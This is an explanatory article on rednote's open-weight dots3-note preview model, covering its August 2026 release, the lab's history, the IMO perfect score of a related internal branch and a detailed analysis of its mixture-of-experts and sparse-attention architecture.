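# dots3-note preview: rednote's open-weight 280B model of August 2026

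## What did rednote release on 14 August 2026?

dots3-note preview is a large language model that accepts text, images, video and audio and answers in text. dots studio, the AI lab of the Chinese social platform rednote (Xiaohongshu), published it on 14 August 2026. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a website where AI labs share their models, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets them use it, change it and sell what they build with it. The model has 280 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion at a time, and it can work with up to 512,000 tokens of material at once. In July another model from the same series, dots3, had scored a full 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad. dots3-note preview is the first of the series that outsiders can run for themselves.

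rednote (2026) gave the release date in a press release two days later, and Chinese reports from the same days agree with it. 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026), an article that appeared on the evening of the 14th, puts the release in the small hours of that morning. On the 15th Huawei announced that its Ascend AI servers could already run the model, according to 每日经济新闻's *昇腾0Day适配小红书最新开源大模型dots3-note preview* (2026). Support that quick suggests that Huawei had the files before the public did.

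People can download the model in two versions. One stores its parameters mostly in 16 bits each (BF16), while the other uses 8 bits (FP8) and needs roughly half the memory. dots studio released the weights and the code that defines the network under the Apache licence, and promised to publish a full technical report later.

### The terms in the announcement

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Other parts of the network convert pictures and sound into comparable units before the model processes them. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. A checkpoint is one saved set of parameters. If a lab lets anyone download the checkpoint, the model is open-weight, and other people can run it on their own machines, examine it or train it further. The lab may still keep the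 training data and code secret. Press reports on rednote's models mostly say "open source", which strictly speaking means that more than the weights has been released.

dots3-note preview has two parameter counts because it is a mixture of experts (MoE). In a conventional network, every token passes through all the parameters. An MoE divides much of the network into many parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters a token passes through are called the active parameters. dots3-note preview therefore needs about as much computation per token as a 16-billion-parameter model, but the hardware must still hold all 280 billion parameters because the next token may need any of the experts.

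The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. A token is about three quarters of an English word by the usual rule of thumb, so 512,000 tokens is nearly 400,000 words. Few people will paste in that much text, but the space is more important for agents.

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses a step, such as a web search or a short program, reads the result and chooses the next step. Everything it has done so far takes up room in the context window. The model itself only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to carry out the search, store the notes and start a new attempt when one fails. A model can do much better in one harness than in another, so an agent's score is hard to interpret without knowing the harness.

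### rednote and its lab

rednote started in Shanghai in 2013, according to rednote hilab, the lab's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users post photos, videos and text and hold live streams, much as on Instagram, and they also search the platform for the experience of other people: which hair dryer to buy, where to travel. Outside China it became widely known in early 2025, when, as Deccan Herald's *Rednote joins wave of Chinese firms releasing open source AI models* recounts, some American users moved there over a possible ban on TikTok. The Decoder's *Rednote releases its first open source LLM* put its audience at 300 million users a month.

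rednote trains its own models to pursue the lab's mission, which the press release words as "Create frontier intelligence for daily life". rednote argues that models have improved fastest in mathematics, coding and engineering because right answers there are fairly easy to tell from wrong ones, which gives training a signal to use. But planning a trip, renovating a flat or organising a wedding can take months, the customer cannot list every wish and limit at the start, and prices and flights change along the way. rednote believes that such long-horizon tasks (tasks that take an agent many dependent steps) are an important next frontier for large models and that the industry has given them too little attention. People also already come to its platform to read about them.

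Cheng's *Four years after ChatGPT, Xiaohongshu’s AI restraint gives way to urgency*, based on conversations with current and former employees, describes a more defensive motive. In late 2022 rednote's founder, Mao Wenchao, borrowed an employee's phone to ask ChatGPT about the company's future. The worry was that people who took their everyday questions to a chatbot might stop searching for answers on rednote. In March 2023 the company prepared a separate team to develop a general-purpose model, and in August 2024 it launched Diandian, a lifestyle search assistant that ran on an in-house model called Zhuji.

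In February 2025 Diandian connected to a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek because, according to people familiar with the matter, users' experience with the in-house model had fallen short. A second assistant inside the rednote app, Wenyiwen, used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Rednote therefore knew it could run AI products on other companies' models, but it kept training its own. Several technical staff members told Cheng's outlet that without the ability to train models "you cannot get a seat at the table", and a person close to the company added that a firm without its own models cannot properly judge what the technology can do. These reasons explain the spending better than the mission does, though the mission explains why the lab talks about weddings and floor plans where its competitors talk about code.

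*小红书将内部AI一级部门Dots与公司核心infra团队打通* (陈, 2026) reports that rednote restated its position in a letter to all staff in October 2026. In the letter, the company ranks closely combining models with products above model capability or computing power for its own sake. It also describes itself as a technology application company, whose reasons for developing models differ fundamentally from those of a cloud provider. One product it can combine models with is its in-app question-answering assistant, which dates from 2024 and has more than 100 million monthly users, according to 钛媒体's *小红书打通AI部门与核心infra团队*.

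Sources differ on when the lab began. On its Hugging Face profile, Dots Studio dates its launch to early 2025 and traces its origin to rednote's in-house language model team. 陈 instead gives early 2025 as the launch date of hi lab (short for "humane intelligence lab") and writes that rednote set up Dots, a top-level AI department, only in April 2026. Cheng gives the exact date as 30 April and reports that Dots grew out of hi lab, took in the Diandian app and answers to the company's new president, Ding Ling. Most likely, the studio counts hi lab's first year as its own. The October letter joined Dots with the company's core infrastructure team but kept hi lab as a separate group for long-term research.

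The AI operation at rednote is small compared with those of its competitors. According to Cheng, the company had no more than about 100 people working on AI before a hiring drive in 2026, compared with more than 1,000 on the team behind Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. One technical employee said that rednote had enough processors for simpler work but perhaps not for building a foundation model, a large general model that other products are built on.

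(OpenAI also has something called dots. It is an always-on assistant with its own cloud computer, which OpenAI announced in September 2026 and was extending to more ChatGPT customers in November, as IT之家's *OpenAI 邀部分 Plus 用户体验 dots AI 智能体，移动版 ChatGPT 将为其设独立标签页* (2026) reported. It is a different product from a different company, but news searches for "dots" now mix the two.)

### The earlier dots models

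The lab's first public model was dots.llm1, released in June 2025. It handles only text and is also a mixture of experts, with 142 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active. Deccan Herald, citing the lab's own technical paper, reported that in coding it performed about as well as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series but trailed DeepSeek-V3. Unusually, the lab also published a checkpoint for every trillion tokens of training, so that researchers could study how a model changes as it learns. The Decoder gives the licence as Apache 2.0, while the European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by openness, lists it as MIT. Both licences allow commercial use.

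Two models for visual material followed that summer. dots.ocr turns pages in many languages into structured text and works out their layout. dots.vlm1 answers questions about images. On 6 August 2025, the personal website Jin Daily AI Trivia (2025) described dots.vlm1 as just released and reported that the lab had trained a new image-reading component of 1.2 billion parameters and attached it to a fine-tuned copy of DeepSeek V3, a text model of some 670 billion parameters. The largest model the lab had released up to then therefore got most of its language ability from DeepSeek. In 2026, Cheng found that the dots models had drawn little attention from the industry or from technical people.

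dots.tts, a small text-to-speech model with 2 billion parameters, came out in June 2026. It is built to respond quickly and produces its first audio after 54 to 85 milliseconds, according to AI Research Brief's *dots.tts Hits 54ms First Packet, SWE Agent Self-Evolves Past 50%* (2026).

dots3-note preview brings much of this work together. It reads documents and images, jobs for which the lab had previously released separate models, and it adds audio and video. It cannot speak, so it does not replace dots.tts. Compared with dots.llm1 it has almost twice the parameters in total but only 2 billion more active ones. The share of the network that works on each token has thus fallen from about 10 per cent to under 6. The lab has added a great deal of capacity for storing knowledge and skills at a small extra cost per token, which is the usual reason for choosing a mixture of experts.

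### The dots3 series

rednote plans dots3 as a family with three tiers: note, jazz and aria. They are meant for different needs, depending on how hard the task is, how fast the answer has to come and how much computing the user can pay for. note is the lightest tier, and dots3-note preview is an early version of it.

Even the "lightest" model is too large for a laptop. dots studio recommends a server with eight GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, even for the smaller FP8 checkpoint. 字母榜 calls the model very small, which is fair enough next to the largest closed models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The same article compares a light model to a folding umbrella, which gives less cover than a big garden parasol but is the one people carry every day. That comparison suits a company that buys computing in bulk, or a customer who pays by the token, better than someone running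 the model at home.

In the August announcement, rednote named the other two tiers but gave no sizes or dates and did not commit to publishing their weights. Its only firm promise was that the full version of note would follow "in the near future", also with open weights. It did not name a licence for that version, though the preview's Apache terms are a reasonable guess.

By early December 2026, sixteen weeks after the preview, there was no sign of the full dots3-note, jazz or aria. The most recent news of the lab was its reorganisation on 16 October, and 陈's report on it mentions no new model. A delay of a few months is not unusual for a lab of this size, especially one that reorganised in the meantime. But anyone who wants to test rednote's claims about dots3 has only the preview, an unfinished version of the series' smallest model.

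## Is this the model that scored 42 at the Mathematical Olympiad?

The system that scored 42 was a branch of dots3-note preview, a separate version with the same origin, running inside a harness that dots studio has kept internal. People who download the August checkpoint get neither. rednote entered the system as dots-note-3.0, and much of the coverage treated that entry and the August release as the same model.

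### The July result

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for people under 20. Contestants solve six problems over two days, and each problem is worth 7 points, so 42 is a perfect score. The July 2026 contest in Shanghai had 666 contestants from 117 countries, and seven of them scored 42. Gold medals went to the 55 contestants who scored at least 29, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026).

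AI companies do not compete against the students. The Standard reported that the companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, that they had to submit their solutions within a time limit, and that the organisers graded them. The rules banned human intervention. According to rednote's explanation, reported by Asharq Al-Awsat, this meant that people could not give hints, edit an answer or choose among several solutions the system had produced. A system that writes many proofs must therefore also choose which one to submit.

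dots-note-3.0 received all 7 points on every problem. rednote speaks of a gold medal, but the entry never appeared in the students' ranking, so "a score above the gold line" is more exact. The organisers' grading still makes this stronger evidence than most AI scores, which labs usually measure themselves. Graders can tell from a proof whether it is correct. They cannot tell how much computing went into it, and Asharq Al-Awsat notes that rednote had not published enough for outsiders to compare its resources or its number of attempts with anyone else's.

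A year earlier the best AI systems had scored 35. The software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model both solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6. Only six of that year's 630 contestants got full marks on problem 6. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that Google's score was official, while OpenAI had three former IMO winners grade its proofs.

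The gold line in 2025 was 35, according to Onlinekhabar's *चिनियाँ एआई मोडलले बनायो नयाँ रेकर्ड, गणित ओलम्पियाडमा शतप्रतिशत अंक* (2026). That is six points higher than in 2026, which suggests that most students found the 2026 problems harder. An easier exam is therefore unlikely to explain the seven points that AI gained.

### Two companies claimed a first

Huawei reported a perfect score in the same week for a system called Celia (小艺). *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (中华网, 2026) reported the news on the evening of 21 July and included congratulations from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported rednote's score the next day.

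rednote said that no large language model had ever achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging, while Huawei presented Celia as the first agent to do so. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, credits Huawei with the first perfect score and adds that the company used an agent system optimised for competitions, not a general-purpose model.

The claims to be the "first model" and the "first agent" can both be true if taken literally. But according to Onlinekhabar, rednote told China Daily that its entry also used an agent-based reasoning system, so there is little difference between the two claims. Both systems solved the same six problems under the same organisers, so it seems fairest to call it a tie.

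Other systems could probably have done as well. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI. All four scored 42, and Das concluded that "the frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math". But as Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out, agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded those solutions, while the organisers graded only Huawei's and rednote's. The rednote result therefore stands out for its official grading and, if the branch is about as large as the preview, for the modest size of the model behind it.

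### How the entry wrote its proofs

The fullest public description of the method is in *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on 新浪网. dots-note-3.0 read each problem as raw LaTeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians use, reasoned in ordinary language, and ran Python programs to help with the analysis.

It did not use Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean would have required someone, or some system, to translate the problems first. In return, a proof that passes the checker has no logical gaps. A proof in ordinary language comes with no such guarantee, so the entry had to look for its own mistakes. It did this in three stages:

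1. **Proof.** The model tries different approaches and writes several candidate proofs.
2. **Verify.** The model reads the candidates, looks for missing conditions, jumps in logic and loose derivations, and suggests improvements.
3. **Refine.** The model rewrites the faulty parts and combines the results of several rounds into one complete proof.

The refined proof can then go back for another check, and the model can repeat this several times. dots studio calls the loop "recursive self-critique" and regards it as a precondition for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves better. During the Olympiad only the proofs got better, since the loop runs while the model is in use and leaves its parameters as they are. (dots studio also uses self-critiquing in training, where it does change them.)

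Problem 3, for example, is a game between two players named after the ancient Chinese rivals Xiang Yu and Liu Bang. Xiang Yu cuts pieces of wood, and the task is to prove a limit on how much Liu Bang can lose. 汪千桐, a gold medallist at China's national olympiad, told the outlet that people commonly turn such a problem into one about connections in a graph. dots-note-3.0 instead chose pieces whose lengths shrink by a constant factor. It then proved by induction, extending the result from one case to the next, that Liu Bang's total loss stays under the same limit however Xiang Yu cuts. The proof is short, and rednote has put it online.

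### Why repeated checking can raise the score

In a single attempt, the model has to find the right idea and write it out without gaps. A proof with the right idea can still lose points for one forgotten boundary case. With a loop, the model gets more chances to find the idea and can repair a nearly complete proof.

But more attempts help only if the model can tell its good proofs from its bad ones, because it may submit just one per problem. Suppose it writes a correct proof with probability $p$, and its check accepts a correct proof with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. If it keeps writing new proofs until one passes, the chance that the submitted proof is correct is

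$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

If $p$ is 30 per cent on a hard problem, and the check accepts 80 per cent of correct proofs and 10 per cent of wrong ones, the chance of submitting a correct proof rises from 30 to about 77 per cent, after three attempts on average. A much stricter check, which accepts only 40 per cent of correct proofs and 1 per cent of wrong ones, raises the chance to about 94 per cent, but the model needs eight attempts on average. The stricter check rejects more than half of the correct proofs, which is worth it if computing time is available. If the check accepts correct and wrong proofs equally often, the chance stays at 30 per cent however long the loop runs.

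These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that every attempt and every check is independent, which is optimistic when one model does both. A model that uses a false lemma when writing a proof will often miss the error when checking it. Python can help because a program may find a counterexample, which disproves a claim even if the model previously judged it true.

MiniMax, another Chinese lab, has published figures for a similar loop called MaxProof, in which one model writes, criticises and repairs proofs. According to Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair*, the model scored 27 on the 2025 IMO problems in one attempt and 35 with the loop. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the loop raised its score from 26 to 36. The verifier is deliberately set to discard some good proofs to avoid accepting bad ones, much like the stricter check above.

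A gain of eight to ten points is large enough to lift a model from below the 2025 gold line to a gold score, but dots-note-3.0 may not have gained as much. rednote credits iterative self-critiquing for the perfect score, but its press release gives no score for a single attempt, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 42 points self-critiquing added.

### What a download contains

dots studio's own August announcement credits the score to the branch and its harness, as van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, reports. 字母榜 gives much the same account in the body of its article, under a headline that speaks of the first AI with full IMO marks helping people to renovate their homes.

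A branch of a model usually starts from the same parameters and then gets different training. dots studio has not said how much extra training on proofs the branch received, so nobody can judge how close the preview comes to the Olympiad entry.

| | What it is | Olympiad result | Can people download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots3 | The series, planned in three tiers: note, jazz and aria | None as a series; one entry came from the note tier | Only the preview of note |
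| dots-note-3.0 | The Olympiad entry: a branch of dots3-note preview in an internal harness | 42 out of 42, graded by the organisers | No |
| dots3-note preview | The checkpoint published on 14 August 2026 | None | Yes |

The confusion started with rednote's own names. In July its website described dots-note-3.0 as a beta version of the lightest dots3 model and promised to open-source it "in the near future", as Chen reported. Three weeks later rednote released an early version of the lightest dots3 model as dots3-note preview, which was easy to mistake for the promised model. For instance, 杨 (2026) announced in *小红书开源自研大模型dots3-note* that "dots-note-3.0" was now open source.

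rednote's press release avoids that mistake but does not do much to prevent it. It describes the preview as belonging to the same series as the model that scored 42, and further down it credits the score to "the dots3 note series". Both statements are accurate, though a series cannot take an exam.

rednote had also told China Daily that the version used in the evaluation was internal for the time being and would soon be open to the AI community. The preview does not fulfil that promise. The full version of note might, if dots studio merges the branch into it or publishes the branch alongside, but the company has announced neither.

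The model card (the page that describes the download), dots studio's *dots3-note-prev*, lists mathematical and logical reasoning among the tasks for which the lab optimised the model but, unlike the press coverage, does not mention the Olympiad. Users can switch on a reasoning mode and connect the model to tools, so a capable programmer could build a similar loop. They would have to work out the instructions for each stage, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing the final proof.

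### The preview's own mathematics score

dots studio does report a mathematics result for the published model: 90.9 per cent on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-style problems with short final answers. That is a high score. In June 2026 the best open-weight model on the list kept by LLM Stats' *IMO-AnswerBench* was DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, with 89.8. A lead of about one point means little, however, because labs run the test themselves with their own settings. LLM Stats had verified none of the 15 results on its list.

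IMOAnswerBench checks only whether the model's final number or expression is correct, so despite the benchmark's name, a score of 90.9 is not equivalent to an Olympiad mark of about 38 out of 42. If a problem asks for the largest possible value, a model can work out small cases, notice a pattern and answer correctly without knowing why the pattern holds. The same work would earn few points at the Olympiad, because graders mark the proof. A model can also write a fluent proof that relies on an unproved assumption or a theorem that does not exist, and comparing final answers would miss both errors.

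*MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built from newly released competitions, showed how much better models can be at final answers than at proofs. The best models of 2025 did better than the top 1 per cent of human participants on the competitions it included, yet models scored below 40 per cent on that year's IMO proofs. Models have become much better at proofs since then, but some still show a gap. When Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on the 2026 IMO problems, the model got 30 of 42 points, or 71 per cent. That is well below the final-answer scores DeepSeek reports for what is presumably the same model, though the problems differ too.

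Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) also offers the best available hint of what a model like dots3-note preview might do without dots studio's harness. Cline gave eight models the six problems, with one instruction and a tool for submitting a solution. Two AI models graded the anonymized proofs, and a third settled disagreements. One of the eight, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is almost the same size as rednote's model, with 284 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active. It scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5 but only 9 of the 21 points on the other three.

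Cline took each model's best score on each problem from several attempts, which the Olympiad's rules would not allow, so 30 is probably generous. AI grading is also less reliable than the organisers' grading. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test and 35 in Cline's. Even so, the result makes it plausible that a model of this size can reach gold with little help, and that an entry based on such a model needed its harness or special training mostly for problems 2, 3 and 6.

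dots3-note preview was not among Cline's eight models, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2026 problems with its weights. Anyone with a suitable server could try. A low score would be hard to interpret, since the cause could be the missing branch or a weaker harness. A high score would be more informative, but dots studio had the problems and its own correct proofs about four weeks before it published the preview, so a careful tester would first want to know whether any of them had gone into the training data.

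## How is the model built?

dots3-note preview is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers a little. According to dots studio's model card, the vector has 5,120 numbers and the stack has 46 layers. After the last layer, the network uses the vector to give a score to each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each one is to come next.

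Suppose a prompt ends with "The wedding is in Hangzhou, so book a hotel in". When the last "in" enters the network, its vector holds little more than the word's general meaning. Each layer has two parts that add their results to the vector, so later layers can use them. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, which is how "Hangzhou" can influence the next word. The feed-forward part uses only that token's vector and contains most of the parameters.

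dots studio made both parts cheaper than they are in a conventional transformer. The feed-forward part uses only a few of its experts for each token, and the attention part reads only some of the earlier tokens.

### How a token reaches its experts

The first layer is dense: it has one ordinary feed-forward block, and every token goes through all of it. Each of the other 45 layers has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. When a vector arrives, the router scores the 256 routed experts and sends the vector to the eight with the highest scores. The shared expert processes every token, whatever the router chooses. In the usual form of this design, the layer then adds up the results:

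$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector, $T(x)$ is the set of eight chosen experts, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives to expert $i$.

Every layer has its own router, so the "in" from the example passes through 360 of the model's 11,520 routed experts. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose eight experts out of 256, and the next token may get a very different set. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns one expert to hotels and another to algebra. Training adjusts the routers and the experts together, and the resulting division of labour often makes no obvious sense to people. The shared expert can learn what nearly every token needs, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

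The lab's first model, dots.llm1, had fewer experts per layer and used a larger share of them for each token. Its configuration file on Hugging Face lists 128 routed and two shared experts per layer, with six routed experts chosen per token. Each token therefore used 8 of the 130 experts in a layer, or 6 per cent, compared with 9 of 257, or 3.5 per cent, in dots3-note preview. The new model has 46 layers instead of 62, but its vectors are a quarter longer.

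### Where the 280 billion parameters are

The sizes on the model card are detailed enough to check the two headline figures. In most recent models an expert is a gated block, which contains three matrices (tables of parameters). Two of them each turn the 5,120 numbers into 1,536. The network passes one of the two results through a simple function and multiplies it, number by number, with the other, so that the first acts as a gate for the second. The third matrix turns the product back into 5,120 numbers. One expert therefore has

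$$3 \times 5120 \times 1536 \approx 23.6 \text{ million parameters.}$$

If each expert is gated, and so has three weight matrices, the 257 experts in each of 45 layers have 272.9 billion parameters in total. The card does not mention gating, but the model's total of 280 billion leaves little doubt about it. If each expert had only two matrices, the experts would have about 182 billion parameters, and nothing else in the language model is big enough to supply the missing 98 billion. The same calculation also works for dots.llm1, putting about 137 of its 142 billion parameters in the experts.

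For a single token, only nine experts per layer count, which gives 9.6 billion. The rest of the model is small by comparison:

| Part of the language model | Total (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 45 layers | 272.9 | 9.6 |
| Feed-forward block of the first layer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vocabulary tables for input and output | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Remainder, mostly attention | 5.3 | 5.3 |
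| **Sum** | **280** | **about 16** |

JANGQ-AI's *dots3 note prev JANG*, a compressed version of the model for Apple computers, indicates that the model does not reuse its input table for output, so there are two vocabulary tables. The input table hardly counts as active, since the network looks up only one row of it. The remainder of 5.3 billion is 280 billion minus the other parameter counts, so rounding alone could make it off by half a billion. The right-hand column adds up to 15.9 billion even though the calculation did not use the published 16 billion, so the two published figures are consistent.

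The table also shows that attention holds about 2 per cent of the parameters but accounts for a third of those that a token uses. The first layer's block is 13,824 numbers wide, nine times the width of an expert, so a token gets the same amount of feed-forward computation in every layer.

vLLM's *dots-studio/dots3-note-prev*, the guide to the model from a widely used program for running language models, lists 288 billion parameters and 17 billion active ones. The encoders, the separate networks that process images and sound, explain the larger total. The vision encoder has 7 billion parameters and the audio encoder 800 million, which brings 280 billion to 287.8 billion. The guide also gives the size of the BF16 checkpoint as 576.9 GB. At two bytes per parameter, that is 288.5 billion.

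The encoders are a less certain explanation for the 17 billion. The vision encoder uses 1.2 billion parameters at a time, so a piece of an image passes through about 17.2 billion parameters, and a piece of sound through about 16.8 billion. Both round to 17. Counting both encoders would give 18 billion, but no piece of input goes through both. vLLM does not explain how it counted, and counting the whole input table as active would give 16.7 billion for text alone, which also rounds to 17.

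### Attention over nearby text

An attention layer calculates a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and gives closer matches larger weights. It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. In the example, the query of the last "in" may match the key of "Hangzhou", whose value then contributes to the vector of "in". A layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different parameters and can pick up different kinds of information.

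Long texts are difficult to process because each layer has to compare every token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. At 524,288 tokens, the limit of the model's context window, each layer would have to make about 137 billion comparisons.

In 33 of its 46 layers, dots3-note preview uses sliding-window attention (SWA), which compares each token only with a fixed number of tokens immediately before it. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Nearby tokens are enough for much of the work in language, such as connecting an adjective to its noun or closing a bracket in a program.

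The model card does not give the size of the window. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, cites windows of 128 tokens for Xiaomi's model and 1,024 for Google's Gemma 3. The settings in *Dots3 Note*, a guide for SGLang, another program for running language models, reserve room for 3 tokens in the window layers for every 100 in the others. That is about 15,700 tokens for one text of maximum length, and the window is presumably much smaller.

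Information can still travel further than one window, because each layer can pass on what the layer below has collected. If the window were 1,024 tokens, 33 such layers could carry a fact at most about 34,000 tokens, or 6 per cent of the full context, and a fact passed through so many layers could easily get lost. The model needs its 13 other layers to connect a question with something 300,000 tokens earlier.

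The card describes the ratio of global to window layers as roughly one to three, although 13 to 33 is closer to two to five. Gemma 3 and Xiaomi's model have five window layers for each global layer, while OLMo 3 and Arcee Trinity have three, so dots3-note has a slightly higher proportion of global layers than any of these.

### Attention over the whole text

The other 13 layers use DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which can reach any earlier token but reads only a selection of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's paper on its model of that name, describes how it works. Before the actual attention, a small component called the lightning indexer estimates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. For the current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$, the score is

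$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j} \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{q}_{t,j} \cdot \mathbf{k}_s\right).$$

The indexer has $H$ heads of its own. Each head $j$ multiplies a short query vector $\mathbf{q}_{t,j}$ for the current token by a short key vector $\mathbf{k}_s$ for the earlier token, and a better match gives a larger result. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a bad match in one head cannot cancel a good match in another. The weight $w_{t,j}$ depends on the current token and determines how much each head counts.

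The layer then keeps the highest-scoring tokens, 2,048 of them in dots3-note preview, and applies ordinary attention only to those. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, it keeps everything. For the last token of a full context, 2,048 tokens are about 0.4 per cent of the text. Over the whole text, the share is about 0.8 per cent, because tokens near the beginning have fewer tokens before them.

A selection like this is useful only if the indexer has learned which tokens matter to the attention layer. According to *IndexCache* (2026), DeepSeek first trained the indexer for a short period to reproduce the weights that full attention gave to each token, keeping the rest of the model frozen. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model, so that the other parts could adapt to attention over fewer tokens. dots studio has not said whether it trained its indexer in the same way or built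 the selection in from the start.

Few models seem to combine DSA with sliding windows, though each is well known. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 101 model entries by design and lists 6 with DSA and 27 with a mixture of local and global layers, but none with both. The collection does not include dots3-note preview. The combination makes sense because most layers then need no indexer, which itself takes a lot of compute on long texts.

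### Smaller keys and values, and a gate

As a model writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Both kinds of layer in dots3-note preview shrink this cache with multi-head latent attention (MLA), another DeepSeek design. Their MLA dimensions differ, according to SGLang's guide. As Raschka explains, MLA compresses keys and values into a shorter vector before storing them and expands them again when the layer needs them. This saves memory but requires an extra multiplication.

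JANGQ-AI puts the cache for a full context at about 7.9 GB. Nearly all of that must belong to the 13 DSA layers, because the window layers can discard everything outside their window. That is about 1,160 bytes per token in each DSA layer, enough for 580 16-bit numbers, while the token's vector has 5,120. DSA alone would not make the cache this small. It reduces how many cached tokens a layer reads at each step, but the layer must still keep them all because the indexer may select any of them later.

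The SGLang guide also mentions attention gates but does not describe them. In ordinary attention the weights must add up to one, so even when nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere, often to the first token. A gate can turn down the head's output. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in experiments by Qiu and colleagues, gates cut the share of attention on the first token from 47 per cent to under 5, and training stayed stable at higher learning rates, which means larger adjustments at each step. If the gates in dots3-note preview are of this type, they would suit an agent working through a long history that is mostly irrelevant to any one step.

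### What the indexer costs

Although the selection limits the main attention to 2,048 tokens, the indexer must still score every earlier token to find them, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length, as in full attention. *IndexCache* reports that the indexer needs about an order of magnitude less compute than the main attention because it uses few heads, short vectors and 8-bit arithmetic, but that its compute becomes significant on long texts.

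This rough estimate of the indexer's arithmetic in dots3-note preview assumes that the indexer is the same size as the one in DeepSeek's model. Modular's *pipelines.architectures.deepseekV3 2*, a page of software documentation, gives DeepSeek's indexer 64 heads with 128 numbers each. Scoring one earlier token then takes 64 × 128 = 8,192 multiplications. For a token at the end of a full context, that adds up to 4.3 billion in one layer and 56 billion in 13 layers. Passing the token through the 16 billion active parameters takes about 16 billion, so choosing which earlier tokens to read would take more than three times as much arithmetic. The two would be equal at a context of about 150,000 tokens.

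dots studio may well have chosen a smaller indexer. *Gated Sparse Attention* describes four heads as typical and the cost as modest, and with four heads of the same length the 56 billion would shrink to 3.5 billion. Whatever its size, the sliding windows help. If all 46 layers had an indexer, as in DeepSeek's own model, this part of the bill would be three and a half times as high.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for the search itself. *HISA* (2026) replaces the indexer's search through every token with a hierarchical one and leaves the attention that follows unchanged. *IndexCache* lets several layers share one selection of tokens, on the assumption that they often need much the same ones. According to Raschka's collection, GLM-5.2 and a preview of Tencent's Hy4 already share selections across layers.

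### What the selection can miss

After months of planning a wedding, the model might have 300,000 tokens of messages, quotes and notes in its context. If the couple asks what the florist charges, the answer is a few tokens long, and the indexer only has to rank those tokens among the top 2,048. This should be easy, because the word "florist" appears in both the question and the notes.

Other questions, such as the total of every payment so far, are harder because the model may need more than 2,048 tokens from all over the text. It does not have to find them all at once, since each of the 13 layers makes its own selection and makes a new one for every token of the answer. But even if no two layers chose the same token, the model could read at most 26,624 tokens directly in a single step, about 5 per cent of a full context, so an agent would do better to write a small program to do the sum.

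DSA can also easily miss a detail that did not look relevant. If a guest mentioned a nut allergy in a message about train times, the indexer may give that message a low score when the model is choosing a dessert. Tokens that the indexer doesn't select have no influence on that layer. Full attention could also overlook the allergy, but the layer would at least have compared the message with the dessert choice.

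*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) gives some idea of how much a model's performance depends on good selection. It tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with versions of the selection that needed less computation because fewer and fewer layers had their own indexer. With one eighth of the indexers, the model's scores on three long-text benchmarks changed by no more than the margin of error. With one thirty-second, the model lost 2.7 points on LongBench, 8.6 on RULER and 29.8 on LongBench v2. Extra training for the remaining indexers reduced the LongBench v2 loss to 5.2 points.

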